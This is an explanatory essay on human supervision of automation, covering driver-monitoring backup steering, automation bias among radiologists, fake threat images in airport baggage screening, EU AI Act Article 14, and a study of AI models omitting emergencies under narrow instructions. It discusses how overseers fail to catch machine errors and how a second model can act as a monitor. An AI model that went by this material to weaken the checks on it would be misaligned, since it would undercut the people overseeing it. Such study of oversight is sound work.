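In shared steering, the driver and the automation both act on the wheel throughout the drive, so control is not handed over all at once. The term "shared control" is sometimes used for systems that share less than this. In the experiment in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, pressing the brake immediately gave the driver full control.

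How much the system helps seems to matter. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Petermeijer and colleagues on steering support that acts only when the car strays too far. This avoided the complacency that resulted from continuous support, but drivers have to do more of the steering themselves.

Resting a hand on the wheel has had inconsistent effects. It made no clear difference to crashes in the Volvo experiments. But in Cabrall and colleagues' experiment, which used a simple desktop simulator, 10 of 13 people supervising with their hands off the wheel did nothing when a fallen tree appeared, compared with 2 of 13 who kept a hand on it. At a second obstacle, two people in each group did nothing. Cabrall and colleagues counted any steering or braking as a response, even if it came too late, so a hand on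 the wheel may make people more likely to respond, but not necessarily in time.

Pipkorn suggests requiring more steering from drivers who seem inattentive. They would first have to rest their hands on the wheel, then resist its movements, and finally steer actively. This might help when a car drifts out of its lane, because the driver would already be correcting its path. It is less likely to help a driver who has seen a stationary vehicle and is waiting for the car to brake.

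### Letting the automation watch the driver

Cabrall and colleagues tested a more radical change, in which the person drives and the automation intervenes only if the driver becomes distracted. People no longer have to notice rare failures of a reliable machine, and the continuous watching is left to the machine, which is better suited to it.

Their 91 participants drove for just under three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop beside the simulator. Some supervised Level 2 automation, some drove with the backup and some drove without any automation. The backup used an eye tracker. Its simplest version took control and gradually slowed the car when the driver had looked away for three seconds, and returned control after the driver had looked at the road for four. Another version intervened only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Only some drivers had a dashboard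 display showing whether the backup was active.

People supervising automation spent 75% of the time visually distracted, compared with 54% for those with the backup and 53% for those driving normally. Supervisors failed to respond to an obstacle in 16 of 52 cases (31%). Drivers with the backup were clearly not trying to avoid the obstacle in only 3 of 102 encounters (3%). These figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers inspected steering and braking data for the supervisors but relied on an experimenter's impression for the others.

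Drivers who had the backup, however, hit the obstacle in 45 of their 102 encounters, while those driving normally had no collisions in 24. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the 45 collisions to malfunctions in their system. In another 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. In five more, the experimenter did not observe whether the driver was aware of the obstacle.

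The backup also had a handover problem, because a driver who looks up and sees a tree cannot wait four seconds for control. The simulated automation could not detect either obstacle, so it kept driving straight while the driver tried to steer away. A practical version would have to give up control as soon as the driver steered or braked, and recognise more of what was ahead.

Cabrall and colleagues prefer the version that also considered the road, because it was in control only 17% of the time, compared with 56% for the simpler version. Among drivers whose dashboard displayed the backup's status, satisfaction was also higher with this version. The researchers conclude that it was no less safe, based on time spent off the road and drivers' own ratings. But drivers with this version hit the obstacle in 33 of 50 encounters, compared with 12 of 52 for the simpler version, which slowed the car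 more. The malfunctions make it hard to know how much of that difference a working system would remove.

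## Human oversight outside the car

Findings about drivers apply only in part to other supervisors, some of whom can check an item again. A radiologist can go back to a scan an hour later, and an airport can send the same bag through the X-ray machine again, but a driver who misses a stopped car gets no second look. Four features of a job help show how far the findings apply: how rare errors are, how much time the supervisor has, whether they know what an error looks like, and whether they can look at the item again.

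| Job | How rare are errors? | Time to respond | Does the supervisor know what an error looks like? | Can they look again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising a Level 2 car | Very rare, perhaps years apart | Seconds | Partly | No |
| Reading mammograms with AI | Rare, because few women screened have cancer and the AI finds most cancers | No fixed limit, but often under a minute | Mostly | Yes |
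| Screening baggage | Real bombs are extremely rare | Seconds per bag, but the screener can stop the belt | Partly, because people hide them | Yes |
| Supervising driverless vehicles remotely | Depends on the fleet | Seconds if the vehicle is moving | Partly | Only if the vehicle has stopped |
| Reviewing text or code written by AI | Varies widely | Usually minutes or more | Often not | Yes |

### Cancers that the software does not mark

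Software for reading mammograms marks areas as suspicious. If radiologists come to rely on the marks, they may search the rest of the image less carefully and miss a cancer there.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without help, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen cases that the AI often got wrong. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

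Readers found a median of 71% of the 14 cancers the AI had missed when they read without it, and 39% when they read with it. But on the 14 mammograms with false marks, they did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. Readers who believed the marks would have done worse on these. Perhaps they took the absence of a mark as reassurance and dropped suspicions about areas the AI had not marked, which would have led them to report fewer real cancers and fewer false alarms. But everyone read without the AI first, and no comparison group read the cases twice without it, so readers may just have become stricter about what they reported the second time.

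Eye tracking provides only weak evidence that readers searched less with the AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second with it and 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks, and over that time the difference is less than one fixation. Fixations were also slightly shorter in some cases with the AI. According to the researchers' abstract and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, these were the cases with false marks, but AuntMinnie reports that they were the missed cancers. Hall adds that the readers had little experience with AI, so their habits may change with practice, for better or worse.

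An earlier eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues found a clearer change in where people looked. The participants were 12 radiologists from 10 institutions, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025). With AI, they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They also detected cancer more accurately. A pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that radiologists covered more of the lungs when the software drew boxes on the image, so marks do not always narrow the search.

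Software that marks suspected cancers can lower readers' detection of the cancers it leaves unmarked and still raise detection overall. Suppose that it marks 85% of cancers. Working alone, readers find 85% of the cancers it would mark and 71% of the others. With the software, they find 95% of the marked cancers and 39% of the unmarked ones. Readers would then find 83% of all cancers alone and 87% with the software. At the same detection rates, the benefit disappears if the software marks fewer than about 76% of cancers. This may be why studies seem to disagree. Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after Taib and colleagues' results appeared in *Radiology*, the same journal published a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of specialists.

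Marks may also help with satisfaction of search, a problem that radiologists have even without AI. After finding one abnormality, people are more likely to miss a second. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that people stop searching too early. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* examined scans for cancer that had spread to the liver. Software that found 71% of the tumours by itself helped to offset the effect, probably by pointing out tumours that radiologists would have overlooked after finding an obvious one.

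Experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experiment shows that people accept a wrong answer on the screen, which may not be the same error as overlooking an unmarked cancer.

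According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, earlier experiments suggest that people over-rely on marks more when they see them from the start than when the marks appear after a first decision. Pesapane likewise advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's. A radiologist has time to do this, but a driver deciding whether to brake does not.

### Fake bombs in real bags

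Baggage screeners search for things that almost never appear. Rarity makes observers stricter about reporting a target, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that people also look at fewer of the objects in each image. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' real bags:

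1. The system selects a bag at random and adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item.
2. A screener who suspects something presses a button.
3. The system immediately tells the screener whether it had inserted an image.
4. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake item. If it had not, staff search the bag.

Airports insert fake threats into the X-ray images of about 1–4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The rate was 2.9% at the European airport they studied, so a screener checking 200 bags would see about six fake threats. The system gives screeners something to find and frequent feedback. It also records how many they find, and EU rules require extra training for those who find too few.

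Buser and colleagues tested whether the score reflects how well screeners detect real items. They analysed 1.2 million inserted images seen by 728 screeners over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real banned items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, and those who did better on inserted images also caught more of the real items. An average screener would have a 79% chance of catching a real item, and one with a score one standard deviation higher would have a chance of roughly 85%.

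However, the inserted images were easier to find than the real items, so a screener who finds 90% of the inserted images will probably find a smaller share of real threats. The score also became less useful for distinguishing between screeners over time. In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last six months, it took 189 images because most screeners were scoring close to the maximum. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images.

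Some inserted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34% of these had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario. For example, a weapon might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. A screener who presses the button and learns that the system inserted nothing may also be falsely reassured that the bag is safe.

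Neither study compared screeners who saw inserted images with screeners who did not, so neither shows that the practice improves detection of real threats. Laboratory results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missing rare targets that Wolfe and colleagues tested. Only one, giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. Mixing common targets with the rare ones did not help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases in breast screening was no better than having two people read each image. Becker and colleagues found that the benefit is mostly limited to the kind of target shown, so an airport's inserted images may do little to help screeners detect threats that nobody has thought of.

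The method depends on the screener being able to look again after the system removes the fake bomb and before the bag moves on. A car traveling at 70 mph cannot safely show its driver a fake stopped vehicle. Someone reviewing AI-written documents could receive a few with deliberate mistakes, as long as the system removed those documents before anyone used them.

### Remote supervisors and people who review AI output

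A person in a control centre may watch a driverless vehicle or answer its requests for help. The driving experiments described earlier all tested people in a car or a car simulator, so they apply to remote supervisors only by analogy.

The analogy is closest if the person is supposed to catch sudden hazards. Suppose someone watches ten vehicles on separate screens and looks at each for three seconds in turn. Each vehicle then goes unwatched for 27 seconds at a time, and at 30 mph it covers about 360 metres in that time. Every switch between screens could also hide a change, as happened with military command staff. A remote supervisor would almost always be too late, so the vehicle would have to recognise the hazard and stop by itself.

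The analogy is weaker when the vehicle stops and sends a request for help, because the supervisor then knows that something is wrong and may have minutes to look around. But the vehicle will not send a request about a hazard it has not detected.

Researchers know more about people who review AI output, mainly from studies in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence that people who make decisions with AI assistance show automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The strength and duration of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance led some pathologists to miss cancers, and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

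Applying these findings to people who approve computer code or legal summaries requires a further analogy. These reviewers usually have time to reread the work, which helps, but they often do not know what a mistake will look like, and some mistakes are omissions. A cancer that the software fails to mark is still in the mammogram, but if an AI summary of a long medical record leaves out a drug allergy, the reviewer can find the omission only by checking the record.

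### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
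- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. A second check adds less if the second person already knows what the first decided.

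These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars and airport security equipment largely to their own rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

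The article addresses over-reliance but does not mention limits of perception such as lapses of attention, the fall in detection over a long watch or the difficulty of finding rare errors. It also does not require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors its overseers catch. An organisation could comply with the wording by teaching its staff about automation bias and giving them a stop button, even if the staff missed most errors.

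Awareness seems to help in some tasks. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people relied less on the software after learning about its drawbacks, and still benefited from its correct marks. But people who search an image can respond to a warning by searching for longer, and awareness probably helps least when there is no time to check. The Volvo drivers knew that they had to supervise the car, yet some still hit the obstacle.

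### A machine as the second watcher

An organisation can use a machine to check for things a person has missed, instead of asking a person to watch a machine. This works best if the two miss different things. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* describes a test of three programs on 3,902 examinations for bleeding in the brain, 176 of which showed a bleed. The software flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of those, which left 8 that only software caught. Another 209 examinations needed further review because at least one of the radiologists or programs had suspected a bleed, but they turned out to be clear.

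People also miss things that are obvious afterwards. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 26% of the breast cancers that people had missed were very visible in retrospect, compared with 17% of those that AI had missed. A machine that does not get bored or distracted might catch many of the visible cancers that people miss.

However, an AI model can also leave out something important because of how its task is worded. In June 2026, Shin tested this in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* with 64 written descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and a separate emergency, such as a collapsed lung. Shin asked four models for a detailed work-up of the nodule, a report on only the nodule, or all clinically significant findings. In a second test, Shin asked the models either to count the ribs in chest images or to describe everything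 in them. Each image had a yellow star or a faint disc on one lung as an unexpected object, like Drew's gorilla.

| Model | Reported the emergency when asked for a nodule work-up | Reported it when told to report only the nodule | Reported the star while counting ribs | Reported the star when asked to describe everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
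| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | 50% | 79% |

When asked for all significant findings, every model reported the emergency nearly every time. The models did better on narrow questions about 36 similar descriptions of traffic. When asked only about the vehicle ahead, they still reported hazards such as a child entering the road 58–97% of the time.

More capable models did not always do better. On 24 of the scan descriptions, GPT-5 never reported the emergency when given a narrow task. However, many of its replies were empty, and only 9 comparisons remained for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the emergency at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83–96% of the time, even when the instructions forbade it to mention other findings.

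The preprint has several weaknesses. Shin is its only author, and other AI models judged most of the answers. These judges usually received only the first 1,500 characters of an answer, so they may have missed an emergency mentioned later. When Shin repeated the nodule work-ups three weeks later and gave the judges whole answers, the two GPT-4o models reported the emergency about 20% of the time instead of 8–9%. The 12 images included two duplicates, an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment, although leaving these out did not change the overall pattern. When asked to describe everything, GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36% of the images that had none. The newer models released since June may behave differently.

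The likeness to human inattention is limited. Experimenters ask people who watch the gorilla film whether they noticed anything else, but Shin instead gave the models the same material again with a broader instruction. A model told to report only the nodule may simply be following that instruction when it mentions nothing else. Shin replies, correctly, that instructions also cause the blindness in human experiments, but nobody told the people counting passes to report nothing else. Counting ribs is a closer parallel because the task does not forbid a model to mention the star, though a good answer need not mention it.

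Shin accepts that the mechanism is probably different. A person concentrating on the ball may have taken in very little about the gorilla, whereas the models could report the emergency when the instruction allowed it. The length of the answer seemed to matter more than how much work the task involved. With one narrow question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the emergency. Answers were longer with three questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then mentioned the emergency 88% of the time, although the GPT-4o models still never did.

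This difference makes the omission easier to fix in a model than in a person. Shin gave a second model GPT-4o mini's narrow reports on 24 scans, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag anything critical the reports had left out. GPT-4o mini had reported none of the 24 emergencies, and the second model caught them all. On 24 similar descriptions without an emergency, the second model raised three false alerts but did not invent an emergency in any of them.

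Three false alerts in 24 could be a lot in a hospital where such omissions are rare. Suppose that 10 reports in 1,000 leave out an emergency, and the second model catches all 10 but raises false alerts at the same rate as in Shin's test. It would flag about 134 reports, 124 of them falsely. A person would have to check them all, knowing that more than nine in ten were probably false alerts.
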